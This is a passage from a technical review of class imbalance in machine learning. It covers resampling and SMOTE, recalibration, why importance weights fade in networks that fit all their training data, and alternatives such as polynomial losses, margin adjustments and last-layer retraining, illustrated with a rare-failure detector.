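With a slope of 0.22, two patients whose predicted odds differ by a factor of 100 have actual odds that differ by a factor of about 2.8. A constant correction cannot fix this, but Platt scaling and isotonic regression, the methods in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, can both pull extreme predictions back towards the average. This is probably the main reason for the disagreement.

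The measures also differ. Expected calibration error averages over all cases, so mistakes about a few high-risk patients barely change it. Overestimating risk by 30 percentage points for 1% of patients adds at most 0.003 to the error. The calibration slope is more sensitive to such predictions. Four of the five datasets in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* were also less imbalanced, with at most 3.2 common cases per rare one, compared with 49 in the 2% scenario. That study recalibrated only the SMOTE models, so it provides no direct evidence that one recalibration step corrects the effects of undersampling. Phelps and colleagues showed that Platt scaling can fail after undersampling when its input is raw probabilities.

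The results suggest that recalibration can correct most of the miscalibration that balancing causes if it adjusts the slope as well as the intercept and has enough labelled data. It is less clear whether balancing was worthwhile. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* compares recalibrated SMOTE models with a baseline that was not recalibrated, and the gradient-boosting half of that baseline was already poorly calibrated. Some of the improvement from 0.052 to 0.021 may therefore be possible without SMOTE. Recalibration also used 30% of the training data, and the final AUC was 0.848, slightly below the 0.850 of the models without balancing.

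Van den Goorbergh and colleagues argue that balancing and then recalibrating is worth the effort only if the balancing improves the ranking. Carriero and colleagues did find such cases. In the 2% scenario, undersampling raised the AUC of support vector machines from 0.71 to 0.84 and of random forests from 0.78 to 0.82. But plain logistic regression reached 0.84 with no balancing at all. (The simulated predictors followed normal distributions, which suit logistic regression well.)

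### When balancing helps

Balancing has helped weak learners most. *To SMOTE, or not to SMOTE?* (Elor and Averbuch-Elor, 2022) compared five oversampling methods across 73 datasets and seven kinds of classifier. SMOTE raised the average AUC of small neural networks from 0.673 to 0.804 and of single decision trees from 0.790 to 0.808. CatBoost, the strongest classifier, scored 0.889 without balancing and between 0.885 and 0.889 with it. No balanced weak learner matched CatBoost, so these gains matter mainly to someone who cannot use a stronger model.

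Balancing also helps when the decision threshold is fixed at 50%, as it may be in an old system that outputs only a yes or no. Elor and Averbuch-Elor measured this with the *F1 score*, which combines precision and sensitivity. At a fixed threshold, SMOTE raised CatBoost's average F1 from 0.444 to 0.529. Choosing the threshold on held-out data instead of balancing gave 0.532. For the small neural networks, however, choosing the threshold raised F1 from 0.188 to only 0.303, while SMOTE raised it to 0.411.

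*SMOTE* (Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues, 2002) had also compared its method with moving the threshold. On a dataset of speech sounds, combining SMOTE with undersampling gave a decision tree better trade-offs between sensitivity and false alarms than changing the tree's bias towards the rare class. This result came from one dataset and a weak learner, so it agrees with the later results.

Resampling can take more or less compute than tuning a threshold. Undersampling greatly reduces the compute needed for training, since a model of the running example would need 2,000 conversations instead of a million. Oversampling makes the dataset larger and adds settings to tune, and the model must be retrained for each value tried. Tuning a threshold requires training the model only once.

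Some of the published support for balancing comes from how researchers chose their settings. When Elor and Averbuch-Elor picked the settings that did best on the test data, SMOTE and its variants appeared to help every classifier, including CatBoost. When they used separate validation data to pick the settings, the benefit disappeared for the strongest classifiers. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* found that 35 of 71 studies chose settings using results on the evaluation data.

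The review also includes its own comparison across dozens of classification tasks. SMOTE did better than no balancing in 83.5% of comparisons on a score that depends on the decision threshold, but in only 49.7% on AUC. It worsened the Brier score in 470 of 636 comparisons. SMOTE also made TabPFN-3.5, a large neural network pretrained on synthetic tables, worse at both ranking and calibration.

### From clinical tables to large neural networks

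Clinical tables have fixed columns, such as age and blood pressure, whereas a large neural network learns its own features from raw text or images. Balancing could change which features it learns, and experiments on tables can't detect that. Work on images gives some indication that it does. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* describes a method that learns features from data in its original class proportions, then retrains only the final classifying layer on balanced data. Its developers reported that this worked better than balancing from the start.

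SMOTE has no obvious equivalent for text, because there is no conversation halfway between two others. Researchers can instead interpolate between a network's internal representations, but the resulting points may not closely resemble real failures. The outcomes in the clinical studies were also at least ten times as common as the failures in the running example.

The results for small networks in these studies don't show how larger ones would behave. After balancing, the predicted probabilities of the network that Andersen and colleagues retrained shifted by almost as much as the change in prevalence implies, and it ranked patients no better, while the networks that Elor and Averbuch-Elor trained ranked cases much better. A large network can often fit every training example, including all the copies. If the explanation for the boosted model in the clinical table is right, oversampling might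 then affect a large network's probabilities much less than the class balance suggests, and the same could be true of importance weights.

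## Training experiments: importance weights fade in networks that fit all their data

A developer can also try to correct the bias from an enriched set during training by multiplying the loss on each non-failure by 999, so that mistakes on non-failures count as much as they would across all the traffic. For logistic regression, this is the weighting method that Manski and Lerman published in 1977. In a large neural network, the same weights can have almost no effect by the end of training. The weights determine which training errors a model avoids when it can't avoid them all, but a network trained to *interpolation* classifies every training example correctly.

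### Cats, dogs and class weights

In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2019) trained a network to tell cats from dogs using 5,000 photographs of each. They used 17 weightings, from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs, and repeated each one from nine random starting points. Each run lasted 1,000 *epochs*, or passes through the data.

Early in training, networks with a heavier weight on dogs labelled more of the test images as dogs, as expected. The differences then shrank, and after 1,000 epochs the weights had no clear relationship to the share of images that a network labelled as dogs. This was true for new photographs of cats and dogs, photographs of other things, such as trucks and frogs, and random noise.

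The networks also tended to classify individual images the same way. Byrd and Lipton took a majority vote of the nine runs for each of the 17 weightings, and on average 82% of these votes agreed on a test image's label. Single runs with the same weights but different starting points agreed 78% of the time. Majority votes vary less than single runs and should agree more often even if the weights have no effect, so these figures can't rule out a small lasting effect.

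The weights may have had little effect only because almost every photograph clearly shows either a cat or a dog, so the best classifier is the same whatever the weights. Byrd and Lipton therefore repeated the experiment after giving 5% of the training images in each class the wrong label. A clear picture of a cat then had a 1 in 20 chance of being labelled "dog", which is odds of 1 to 19. With a weight above 19:1 in favour of dogs, the classifier with the lowest weighted loss would label even clear cats as dogs. The trained networks did not do this, and the weights still had little effect. The networks had memorised the wrong labels along with the right ones.

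The effect of the weights also faded in a language model, but much more slowly. Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT to judge whether two sentences have the same meaning. Developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs on a task like this, but with the more extreme weights, the share of pairs that the model called paraphrases took more than 100 epochs to settle. Across all the experiments, the predicted shares began to converge long after the models had reached perfect accuracy on the training data, so the weights can still affect a model's predictions after it reaches that point.

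Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, looked more closely at the early phase. They trained a small network on two common handwritten digits (100 examples each) and two rare ones (10 each). Without weights, the network could tell the common digits apart by step 40, but the rare ones only by step 183. With weights that made up for the imbalance, it learned all the distinctions at a similar pace and had made balanced progress by step 70. In their simplified mathematical model of the network, training ends at the same predictions with or without weights.

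### Why the weights stop mattering

The explanation starts with models that draw a straight boundary. If some such boundary classifies every training example correctly, the data are *separable*, and the usual classification loss can keep falling as the scores grow more extreme. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters in the direction that reduces the loss, then moves the boundary towards the *maximum-margin classifier*, the one that lies as far as possible from the nearest training points.

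This happens because the loss on an example shrinks exponentially as its score grows. Once the scores are large, the examples nearest the boundary account for almost all the remaining loss, and further training mostly pushes the boundary away from them.

Giving a training point a weight of 999 has the same effect on the total loss as including 999 copies of it, though the two can behave differently when each training step uses only a few examples. The copies are all in the same place, so they don't change the distance from the boundary to the nearest point. The maximum-margin classifier therefore stays the same.

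An example with two training points shows how the weights lose their influence. A negative (a non-failure) sits at x = −1 with weight 999, and a positive (a failure) sits at x = +1 with weight 1. The model's score is ax + b, and it predicts "positive" when the score is above zero. With an exponential loss, the total is

999 · e^−(a − b) + e^−(a + b).

For any fixed a, the loss is lowest when the two terms are equal, which gives b = −ln(999)/2, or −3.45. The score is zero at x = −b/a, so the best boundary is at

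x = ln(999) / (2a).

Without weights, the best boundary would be at 0, halfway between the points. The weights move it towards the positive, but by less and less as a grows:

| a | Best boundary | Loss | Training time relative to a = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.003 | about 150 |
| 20 | 0.17 | 0.0000001 | about 3 million |
| 100 | 0.035 | about 10⁻⁴² | about 10⁴¹ |

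(The last column assumes very small steps of a constant size.)

The weight pushes the negative's score away from zero as though that point had trained for 999 times as long. But scores grow only with the logarithm of training time, so the negative's score stays ln 999, or 6.9, further from zero than the positive's while both keep growing in size. When a is 10, the two points score −13.5 and 6.5. When a is 100, they score −103.5 and 96.5, and a difference in size of 6.9 hardly matters.

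The table also shows how slow the process is. Soudry and colleagues proved that the distance from the maximum-margin direction generally shrinks in proportion to 1/log t, where t is the number of steps. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, describes late training as a period when the parameters mainly grow while the boundary slowly turns.

The weights can stop affecting most of a model's decisions long before the model gets near that limit. In the example, the weights lower every score by 3.45, so they change the decision only for inputs that would otherwise have scored between 0 and 3.45. If most new inputs score above 20 or below −20, few decisions will change. This may be why the weights' effect faded within 1,000 epochs in Byrd and Lipton's networks, even though full convergence would take far longer, judging by the table.

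In this example, the weights also only partly correct the predicted probabilities. With the ordinary logistic loss, b is almost the same once a is large, and the score is the log-odds. The weights therefore lower the log-odds by only 3.45, but a change in prevalence from 50% to 0.1% requires a reduction of 6.9.

Most experiments give extra weight to the rare class, whereas correcting an enriched set means giving extra weight to the common one. The mathematics is the same because only the ratio between the weights affects where the boundary goes. Byrd and Lipton tested extra weight on each class.

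### From straight boundaries to neural networks

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) proved the result directly for weighted losses in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. On separable data, a linear model approaches the same maximum-margin boundary whatever the weights, as long as they are all positive and finite. The weights affect only how quickly the model converges, and it converges fastest when the examples closest to that boundary get more weight.

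For nonlinear networks, Xu and colleagues added a penalty on large parameters and let its strength shrink to zero. The network's margin, measured relative to the size of its parameters, then approaches the same maximum whatever the importance weights. The proof assumes that the network can separate the data and has no intercept terms. It does not show that the predictions are the same, since two networks with equal margins could still classify new inputs differently.

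Developers sometimes change the weights during training, for example by giving more weight to whichever group the model currently handles worst. Zhai, Dan and colleagues showed in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022) that this doesn't avoid the problem. They trained a linear model with a squared loss on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, using no weights, fixed weights or weights that changed during training. All three methods approached the same parameters.

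In this model, each training step adds some combination of the six images to the parameters, so the total change is also a combination of those images. Only one such combination fits all six labels exactly, and the weights affect only how training reaches it. Zhai and colleagues extended the result to very wide neural networks trained with the squared loss, where the gap between weighted and unweighted predictions shrinks towards zero as the width grows. For the usual classification loss, their proof needs a penalty that keeps the parameters finite, because the approximation it relies on fails when the parameters grow without limit.

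Their theory also assumes long training. They acknowledge that very wide networks may behave differently from ordinary ones, so the experiments are better evidence about the networks people use.

### Models that still have errors to trade

Weights still affect a misspecified model because it has to make some errors. Suppose the true relationship is y = x² and the training data are the points (1, 1) and (3, 9), but the model is a straight line through the origin, y = cx. With equal weights, the least-squares fit is c = 2.8. Giving the first point a weight of 99 lowers c to 1.17, which fits that point much better and the second much worse. A model that also had an x² term would fit both points exactly, whatever the weights.

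Hidetoshi Shimodaira developed this use of weights for covariate shift in 2000. Kimura and Hino note that the classical results showed that the weights help parametric models, which have a fixed form.

Weights also matter when cases with identical inputs have different labels. Suppose ten failures and ten non-failures in the enriched set have identical inputs. The model has to give all 20 the same score, and without weights the best probability is 50%. Weighting the non-failures by 999 makes it 10/(10 + 9,990), or 0.1%, which is correct for deployment, and more training doesn't undo this. Xu and colleagues proved a general version for linear models. The part of the data that the model cannot separate has a finite solution that depends on the weights, so changing the weights shifts the boundary.

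A large network, however, may find an accidental detail that distinguishes each of the 20 conversations, such as a user's name or an odd turn of phrase. It can then memorise all the labels, which removes the conflict that gave the weights their influence.

Between these extremes, weights still work but may need to be larger. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, studied the common practice of retraining only a network's last layer. They wanted equal error rates in both classes, for which the standard choice is to weight the rare class by the ratio of the class sizes. Under simplified assumptions, they derived a better weight for the rare class:

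weight = R + (R − 1) · δ / (2π − δ),

where R is the number of common cases per rare one, π is the rare class's share of the data and δ is the number of parameters divided by the number of examples. If the rare class makes up 20% of the data and there are five examples per parameter, the best weight is 7 instead of 4. At two and a half examples per parameter or fewer, no finite weight makes the error rates equal. In tests on real images, the best weight also grew as the retraining set shrank.

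### Regularisation and subsampling

Byrd and Lipton found that some standard training techniques partly restore the weights' effect. One is *L2 regularisation*, which adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared parameters. With this penalty, the weights still influenced the predicted shares after 1,000 epochs. Byrd and Lipton suggest that the penalty stops the parameters from growing so large that the examples nearest the boundary dominate.

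The two-point example shows why a penalty is an unreliable way to correct for sampling. A penalty that held a at 10 would leave the boundary at 0.35, and a stronger one that held a at 5 would leave it at 0.69. The size of the correction would depend on the penalty's strength, which is unrelated to how common failures are in deployment. Byrd and Lipton ask how anyone is supposed to choose the right strength.

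A weak penalty may have no effect. Zhai and colleagues proved that if a very wide network's training loss still gets close to zero, its predictions stay close to those of a network trained with neither weights nor a penalty. In their experiment with six digits, all the methods reached the same solution with a small penalty. A penalty 100 times as strong led them to different solutions, but the model no longer fitted its training data.

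*Dropout*, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, did not restore the weights' effect. This fits the explanation, because dropout doesn't penalise large parameters. The weights still affected a deeper network with *batch normalisation*, which rescales the signals passing between layers, after 1,000 epochs, and their effect faded when Byrd and Lipton removed batch normalisation. But the final layer's parameters were large even with batch normalisation, so keeping scores small cannot fully explain why the weights kept their effect. The choice of loss also matters. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) shows that weights can keep their influence under losses that shrink more slowly than exponentially.

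Removing examples has a much clearer effect than weighting them. When Byrd and Lipton discarded some of the training images of one animal, the networks assigned more test images to the other. The predictions stayed unbalanced even when they reduced the weight on the larger class by the same factor to compensate. Removing examples changes which points lie near the boundary, and reweighting the remaining examples doesn't restore the missing points.

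Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, found the same contrast on two image datasets. In networks large enough to fit all the training data, giving more weight to rare groups failed to reduce errors on those groups, but discarding examples from the common groups worked.

The developer in the running example left out 998,000 non-failures to build the enriched set. A network trained on what remains may flag too many conversations, even with a weight of 999 on each remaining non-failure. Adding more real non-failures gives the network new information about where the boundary between failures and non-failures should be, which extra weight on the same 1,000 conversations cannot do.

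### Do safety classifiers and reward models train for long enough?

The effect of importance weights fades only if a network fits nearly all its training data and then keeps training. Many recent safety classifiers, which detect harmful requests or answers, are trained for far fewer than 100 epochs. *CompanionSafe* (2026) fine-tuned one for a single epoch on 16,846 examples, and *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) also used one epoch. *ExpGuard* (2026) planned three epochs and stopped after the second.

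In a single epoch, the model computes the loss on each example before training on it, so it cannot yet have memorised the label. The weighted loss is therefore a fair estimate of the loss in deployment, and the weights should help training reduce that loss. Some developers use class weights in short runs. *Fine-Tuning Pre-Trained Code Models for AI-Generated Code Detection* (2026) used them for a dataset with a class imbalance of 225 to 1 and trained for at most three epochs. Byrd and Lipton's results with BERT suggest that weights still have a large effect that early in training.

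*Reward models*, which score an assistant's answers to help train it, also tend to have short training runs. *RewardBench 2* (2025) describes one epoch as common practice, though it cites several projects that got strong results with two or more. *RLBFF* (2025) limited one type of reward model to a single epoch because such models are known to overfit after that, but trained another type for three.

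A model can memorise a lot even in a short training run. Cohere's technical report *Command A* (2025) found that its reward models memorised so heavily that their performance collapsed in a second epoch on the same data. A classifier has to memorise only one label per example, which a model with billions of parameters might do within a few epochs. BERT is far smaller, so results from it may not predict how long importance weights would keep their effect in a current model.

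Longer fine-tuning can also be worthwhile, at least for some tasks. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) trained language models to imitate long written solutions. One model correctly predicted 76% of the words and word fragments in its training solutions after one epoch, 98% after 16 and 100% after 32. Memorisation depended mainly on the number of epochs and hardly at all on dataset size. Training the same model for 128 epochs on 400 solutions gave scores 12 to 26 percentage points higher on difficult maths and science questions than training it for one epoch on 51,200.

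These models were learning to write solutions, so the benefit may not carry over to classifiers. But an enriched set of 2,000 conversations is small, so a developer may well want to train on it many times. The weights could then make the full correction, part of it or almost none. Applying the prior-shift adjustment afterwards would correct twice if the weights had already made the full correction, and leaving it out would correct too little if they hadn't.

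The developer can check whether the weights are working by training the model once with them and once without, then comparing the log-odds on held-out conversations. If the unweighted model is well calibrated, the weights should lower the log-odds by about 6.9. A much smaller drop means they have lost much of their effect. It is usually simpler to train without weights, calibrate the scores on held-out examples and then apply the prior-shift adjustment, because the size of that adjustment doesn't depend on how long the network trained.

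## What restores the effect of the weights

When a network fits all its training data, a developer can preserve the effect of importance weights, or achieve it another way, by changing the loss, stopping early, giving each class its own margin, discarding common cases or retraining only the last layer. Most research on these remedies studies the opposite of an enriched set, where one class is rare in the training data, the test data are balanced and the weights favour the rare class. The mechanisms work in either direction, but the recommended settings often do not carry over to enriched sets.

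### A loss that shrinks more slowly

In the earlier example with two training points, the weight of 999 lost its influence because the loss shrank exponentially as the scores grew. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* replaces the exponential with a power. Write z for an example's margin, which is its score if it is a positive and minus its score if it is a negative. The *polynomially tailed loss* is

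ℓ(z) = 1 / [z − (β − 1)]^α for z ≥ β,

where α is positive and the loss below β can be any decreasing function that joins on smoothly and keeps the whole curve convex. With α = 1 and β = 1, the loss on a confidently correct example is 1/z.

For a linear model on separable data, the paper proves that gradient descent with this loss approaches the direction that minimises

Σ wᵢ / zᵢ^α

among all parameter vectors of length 1 that classify every training example correctly. The weights wᵢ appear in this formula, whereas the definition of the maximum-margin classifier does not contain them.

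In the two-point example, the weight of 999 on the negative at x = −1 acts like 999 times as much training as the positive at x = +1 receives. Under the exponential loss, this put the negative's score a constant 6.9 farther from zero than the positive's. Under a loss of 1/z, scores grow with the cube root of training time, so the negative's score ends up about 10 times as far from zero as the positive's. A straight line through scores in that ratio crosses zero ten-elevenths of the way from the negative to the positive, so the boundary settles at x = 0.82. Under the exponential loss, it had fallen back to 0.035 by the time a reached 100.

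The cube root also explains why the paper's proof needs weights much larger than the classical ones. The paper analyses a linear model with far more dimensions than examples, where common examples outnumber rare ones by τ to 1 and the test data are balanced. The classical weight for a rare example is τ, but the proof needs a weight between τ³/2 and 2τ³, or roughly 1,000 for an imbalance of 10 to 1. In so many dimensions the examples barely overlap, so each margin grows almost independently, as in the two-point example. A weight of w makes an example's margin larger by a factor of w^(1/3). The loss is flatter at that larger margin by a factor of w^(2/3), so the example's effect on the model is only w^(1/3) times that of an unweighted one. For a rare example to balance τ common ones, w^(1/3) must equal τ, which makes w equal to τ³.

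With weights in that range, the test error approaches zero as the data grow, provided the class centres are far enough apart. In the same setting, if the imbalance is severe enough, the maximum-margin classifier misclassifies at least a quarter of the rare class, which alone makes its test error at least 1/8. These results don't give the right weight for an enriched set, where the training data are balanced but the deployment data are not.

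The paper then tested neural networks on two image tasks. One used 5,000 cat images and 500 dog images, with a fifth of the images held out for validation. The other used portraits labelled by hair colour and divided into four groups by hair colour and sex. The smallest group had 33 training images and the largest had 1,446. All the networks trained until they fitted every training example. The accuracies below are averages over ten runs, measured on balanced test data.

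| Weights | Cats and dogs, ordinary loss | Cats and dogs, polynomial loss | Hair colour, ordinary loss | Hair colour, polynomial loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.5% | 56.4% | 79.6% | 78.5% |
| Classical | 57.8% | 60.4% | 79.3% | 80.7% |
| Classical, raised to a power | 57.4% | 63.0% | 78.7% | 82.7% |

(The powers were 1.5 for cats and dogs and 2 for hair colour, the largest that allowed stable training.)

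Weights helped under the polynomial loss but not under the ordinary one, as the theory predicts. Without weights, however, the polynomial loss did worse than the ordinary one, so switching to it gained only about three percentage points overall.

Tuning mattered at least as much as the choice of loss. With α and the power both tuned, the polynomial loss reached 67.3% on cats and dogs. The vector-scaling loss, described below, reached 58.6% with the settings its developers had recommended and 69.3% after the researchers searched well beyond them. On hair colour the two losses performed almost equally, at 82.4% and 82.6%.

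### Stopping early

Stopping training early improved accuracy with the ordinary loss about as much as replacing the loss did. With classical weights, the networks scored 57.8% on cats and dogs and 79.3% on hair colour at the end of training. Keeping the version with the best weighted accuracy on validation data raised those scores to 62.5% and 84.9%.

The two-point example gives one reason, since the boundary is still at 0.69 when a is 5. Another comes from Zhao and Thrampoulidis's digit experiment in the previous section, where the unweighted network learned to tell the common digits apart long before the rare ones. With weights, it learned the two groups at a more even pace.

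To explain this order, they modelled the network as the product of two matrices trained with a squared loss, one for the features of each training example and one for the final layer. In this model, the time needed to learn a distinction between classes is inversely proportional to the distinction's strength, which depends on how many examples illustrate it. If common classes are R times as large as rare ones, learning to tell rare classes apart takes √R times as long as learning to tell common classes apart, or about 3 times as long at 10 to 1 and 32 times as long at 999 to 1. Weighting each class by the inverse square root of its frequency keeps the learning times within a factor of 1.41 of one another, whatever R is.

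A detector with only two classes has one distinction to learn, so in this model the weights have no learning order to change. The result is more relevant to a classifier that sorts failures into several kinds. It also describes only how the model fits its training data. Zhao and Thrampoulidis leave predictions on new data to future work, although their network's test accuracy on rare digits improved sooner with weights.

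In practice, it is hard to decide when to stop training. Suppose the developer in the running example holds out 200 failures and 200 non-failures and gives each non-failure a weight of 999. One false alarm then lowers weighted accuracy more than missing all 200 failures does. Selecting the version with the best weighted accuracy would therefore favour a detector that flags nothing over one that catches every failure and raises a single false alarm. A weighted loss on the predicted probabilities is less abrupt, but a handful of non-failures would still dominate it. Holding out more non-failures would help most.

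### Different margins for different classes

Another approach is to require a larger margin on the rare class. Lyu, Zhou and Zhong (2025) explain why in *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification*. They studied maximum-margin classifiers with many features per example. On new data, each class's scores follow a bell curve, part of which lies on the wrong side of the boundary. On the training data, the classifier has moved every score that would have fallen short of the margin up to its edge. In a simulation with 10,000 examples, 4,000 features and a rare class of 15%, this happened to more than half of the rare class. The training scores therefore don't show most of the errors the model will make on new rare cases. Lyu and colleagues found score distributions of the same shape in gene-expression data, photographs and film reviews.

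There are two main ways to change the margins. One adds a constant to the model's score for each class, and the other multiplies the score by a constant. Kini, Oymak and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, combined both with ordinary weights in the *vector-scaling loss*. For two classes, it is

loss = ω · ln(1 + e^ι · e^(−Δz)),

where each class has its own weight ω, shift ι and multiplier Δ.

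Once z is large, this is almost exactly ω · e^ι · e^(−Δz). The shift ι then acts as another weight, so a shift of 6.9 has the same effect as a weight of 999 and fades in the same way. The multiplier Δ instead changes how fast the loss shrinks as z grows. Training makes Δz roughly equal for the examples nearest the boundary, so a class with a tenth of the multiplier gets ten times the margin. In the two-point example, multipliers of 0.1 for the negative and 1 for the positive would put the boundary at 0.82, as the polynomial loss did. Kini and colleagues proved that, for linear models on separable data, the limiting boundary depends only on the ratio of the multipliers.

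Multipliers have the opposite effect at the start of training. When all scores are near zero, a multiplier of 0.1 reduces a class's influence just as a weight of 0.1 would, so the class that should end up with the larger margin starts at a disadvantage. A shift can compensate during this phase, which is the reason for using both.

Shifts are also more useful in practice than their long-run behaviour suggests. *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment* (Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues, 2020) adds the logarithm of each class's frequency to its score during training and leaves it out when making predictions. The added term lowers the scores of rare classes relative to common ones, so the model learns to give rare classes higher scores to compensate. Kini and colleagues tested such shifts on photographs in ten classes, after cutting half the classes to 1% of their original size. Accuracy on balanced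 data was 62.7% with ordinary training, 67.3% with weights, 73.3% with multipliers, 78.2% with shifts and 79.1% with shifts and multipliers together.

Part of the explanation may be that a shift and a weight act differently early in training, even though they end up equivalent. A weight of 999 multiplies an example's gradient by 999 from the first step. A shift of 6.9 at most doubles the initial gradient, but it keeps the gradient large until the margin passes 6.9. If training ends soon after that, much of the shift's benefit remains.

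These accuracies are probably somewhat too high, because Kini and colleagues chose the settings using the same images they reported results on. The combined loss also includes the other two as special cases, so a search over its settings should do at least as well as either. A second experiment avoids both problems by using fixed settings. The task was to classify birds photographed against land or water, and the rarest combination of bird and background made up 1.2% of the training data. After 300 epochs, accuracy on the worst group was 68.1% with ordinary training, 70.1% with shifts, 75.4% with multipliers and 76.7% with both. Here multipliers clearly helped more than shifts, as the theory predicts for long training.

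*Learning Imbalanced Datasets with Label-Distribution-Aware Margin Loss* (2019) uses larger shifts for rarer classes and adds weights only after an initial period of training without them. In the ten-class task above, the shifts alone gave 66.6%, and adding the weights late raised this to 76.9%. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that weights matter mainly at the start of training. The paper suggests that the delay lets the network learn good features before the weights can interfere, but says that theory does not yet fully explain the success.

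Many networks output a separate score for each class, and the developer could multiply each score by its own constant. Mor and Carmon (2025) show in *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* that with two classes, this does not move the limiting boundary. To move it, the multiplier has to apply to the difference between the two scores and depend on the example's true class, as in the two-class formula above. This may be why per-class multipliers scored 60.2% in the experiment with cats and dogs, no better than ordinary training.

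### Discarding common cases

Discarding common cases changes the boundary even in a network that fits everything, but it also throws away information. Mor and Carmon's model puts numbers on both effects. Each class is a cloud of points around its own centre, in a space with far more dimensions than there are examples. A maximum-margin classifier with no intercept then misclassifies about this share of the rare class:

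Q( s√N_r / √(1 + N_c/N_r) ).

N_r and N_c are the numbers of rare and common training examples, s measures how distinct the classes are, and Q(t) is the share of a standard normal distribution above t. Adding common examples increases this error. In the model, the classifier is essentially the sum of the examples in one class minus the sum in the other, so the random variation in a very large class outweighs the signal from a small one.

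Suitable margins remove the problem. If the two classes are equally distinct, the best margin for each class is inversely proportional to its size, which turns the two sums into averages. The error becomes

Q( s / √(1/N_r + 1/N_c) ),

and adding examples of either class can only reduce it. The table applies both formulas to the running example, with s set to 0.1 for illustration.

| Training | Failures | Non-failures | Share of failures misclassified |
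|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,000 | 999,000 | 46% |
| Ordinary, after discarding | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.3% |
| Best margins | 1,000 | 999,000 | 0.08% |

Discarding non-failures gives most of the benefit, but it leaves an error about 16 times as high as the best margins do. The model is highly simplified, and real conversations would not form two tidy clouds. Still, it suggests that discarding is a simple and fairly safe choice, though not the best one, for a developer who has all million conversations.

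Adding an intercept makes ordinary training even worse in this model. As the number of dimensions grows, the error on the rare class approaches 100%, because the intercept shifts predictions toward the larger class. Mor and Carmon saw the same failure in simulations.

Discarding common examples had mixed results on real images. In the study of polynomial losses, discarding cats until they matched the dogs in number gave 58.5% accuracy, slightly below ordinary training on all the images, perhaps because only about 800 remained. On hair colour, discarding raised accuracy on the worst group from 43.1% to 72.1%, compared with 53.3% for the tuned polynomial loss. The standard error was 8.6 percentage points, so the size of that advantage is uncertain, but no other method tested did as well on the worst group.

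### Retraining only the last layer

The weights can also regain their influence if the part of the model being trained is too small to fit every example. A developer trains the whole network as usual, freezes all but the last layer, and then retrains that layer, with the weights applied, on examples that were not used in the first round. The last layer may have only a few hundred parameters, so it usually gets some examples wrong, and the weights influence which ones.

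The tuned weights that Stromberg and colleagues derived for this case make better use of the data than discarding common examples does. In one of their examples, the rare class makes up 20% of the data, there are five examples per parameter, and the best weight is 7 instead of the usual 4. If each class centre is two standard deviations from the midpoint between them, their formulas give an error of 5.5% in each class with the tuned weight and 9.1% with discarding. The gap closes as the number of examples per parameter grows.

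Applying the formula to a real network requires a judgement about how many parameters count. Stromberg and colleagues counted three instead of hundreds for their portrait data, because three directions in the network's features held 99% of the variation. With 20 retraining examples, a fifth of them from the rare class, this gives a weight of 5.8 instead of 4. The tuned weights came close to equalising the errors in several image tasks, but this way of counting parameters is a rule of thumb. In the simulations, weighting could also do harm when the classes were very easy to tell apart, although errors were then tiny with or without it.

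The formula is meant to equalize error rates between the two classes, so it gives a weight of 1 for a balanced dataset such as the enriched set. A developer who wants the last layer to reflect deployment would still weight each non-failure by 999. With 1,000 examples of each class and a few hundred features, the layer might well separate the two classes completely, and then those weights would gradually lose their effect too.

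### Good decisions do not require good probabilities

Researchers judge nearly all these methods by balanced accuracy or by the error on the worst class. Menon and colleagues show that the best classifier for balanced accuracy assigns each case to the class that would be most likely if all classes were equally common. When failures are one in 1,000, a classifier can score well on this measure and still raise many false alarms. The detector in the running example misses 10% of failures and flags 1% of non-failures, so its balanced accuracy is 94.5%, but 92% of its flags are wrong.

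The enriched set contains equal numbers of each class, so ordinary training on it already optimizes for balanced accuracy without any of these methods. These methods are more useful to a developer who trains on all one million conversations and finds that the network has learned little about failures.

A better boundary does not make the scores valid as probabilities. Under the polynomial loss, the boundary in the two-point example stays at 0.82 while the scores on both sides keep growing in magnitude. Reading them as log-odds would give ever more extreme probabilities, and the boundary need not correspond to a 50% chance of failure in deployment. Multipliers cause a similar problem because they scale the scores of the two classes by different amounts.

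The alternative is to train without weights and adjust the outputs afterwards. Menon and colleagues describe this as the counterpart of their training loss. If the training problem is convex, subtracting the logarithm of each class's frequency after training should give the same answer as building it into the loss, but a neural network may reach a different solution. Both Menon and colleagues and *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) note that the original outputs have to be calibrated, as explained earlier.

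*Prior2Posterior* (2024) argues for subtracting the frequencies in a trained model's effective prior, which can differ from the class shares in its training data. It estimates that prior from the model's own predicted probabilities. For a calibrated model, the effective prior matches the class shares, since its average prediction on the enriched set would be 50%. If a detector averages 40% on held-out enriched data, it is not calibrated, and changing the divisor may correct the average without correcting the extreme predictions. Fitting both a slope and an intercept on those held-out labels corrects more of the miscalibration.

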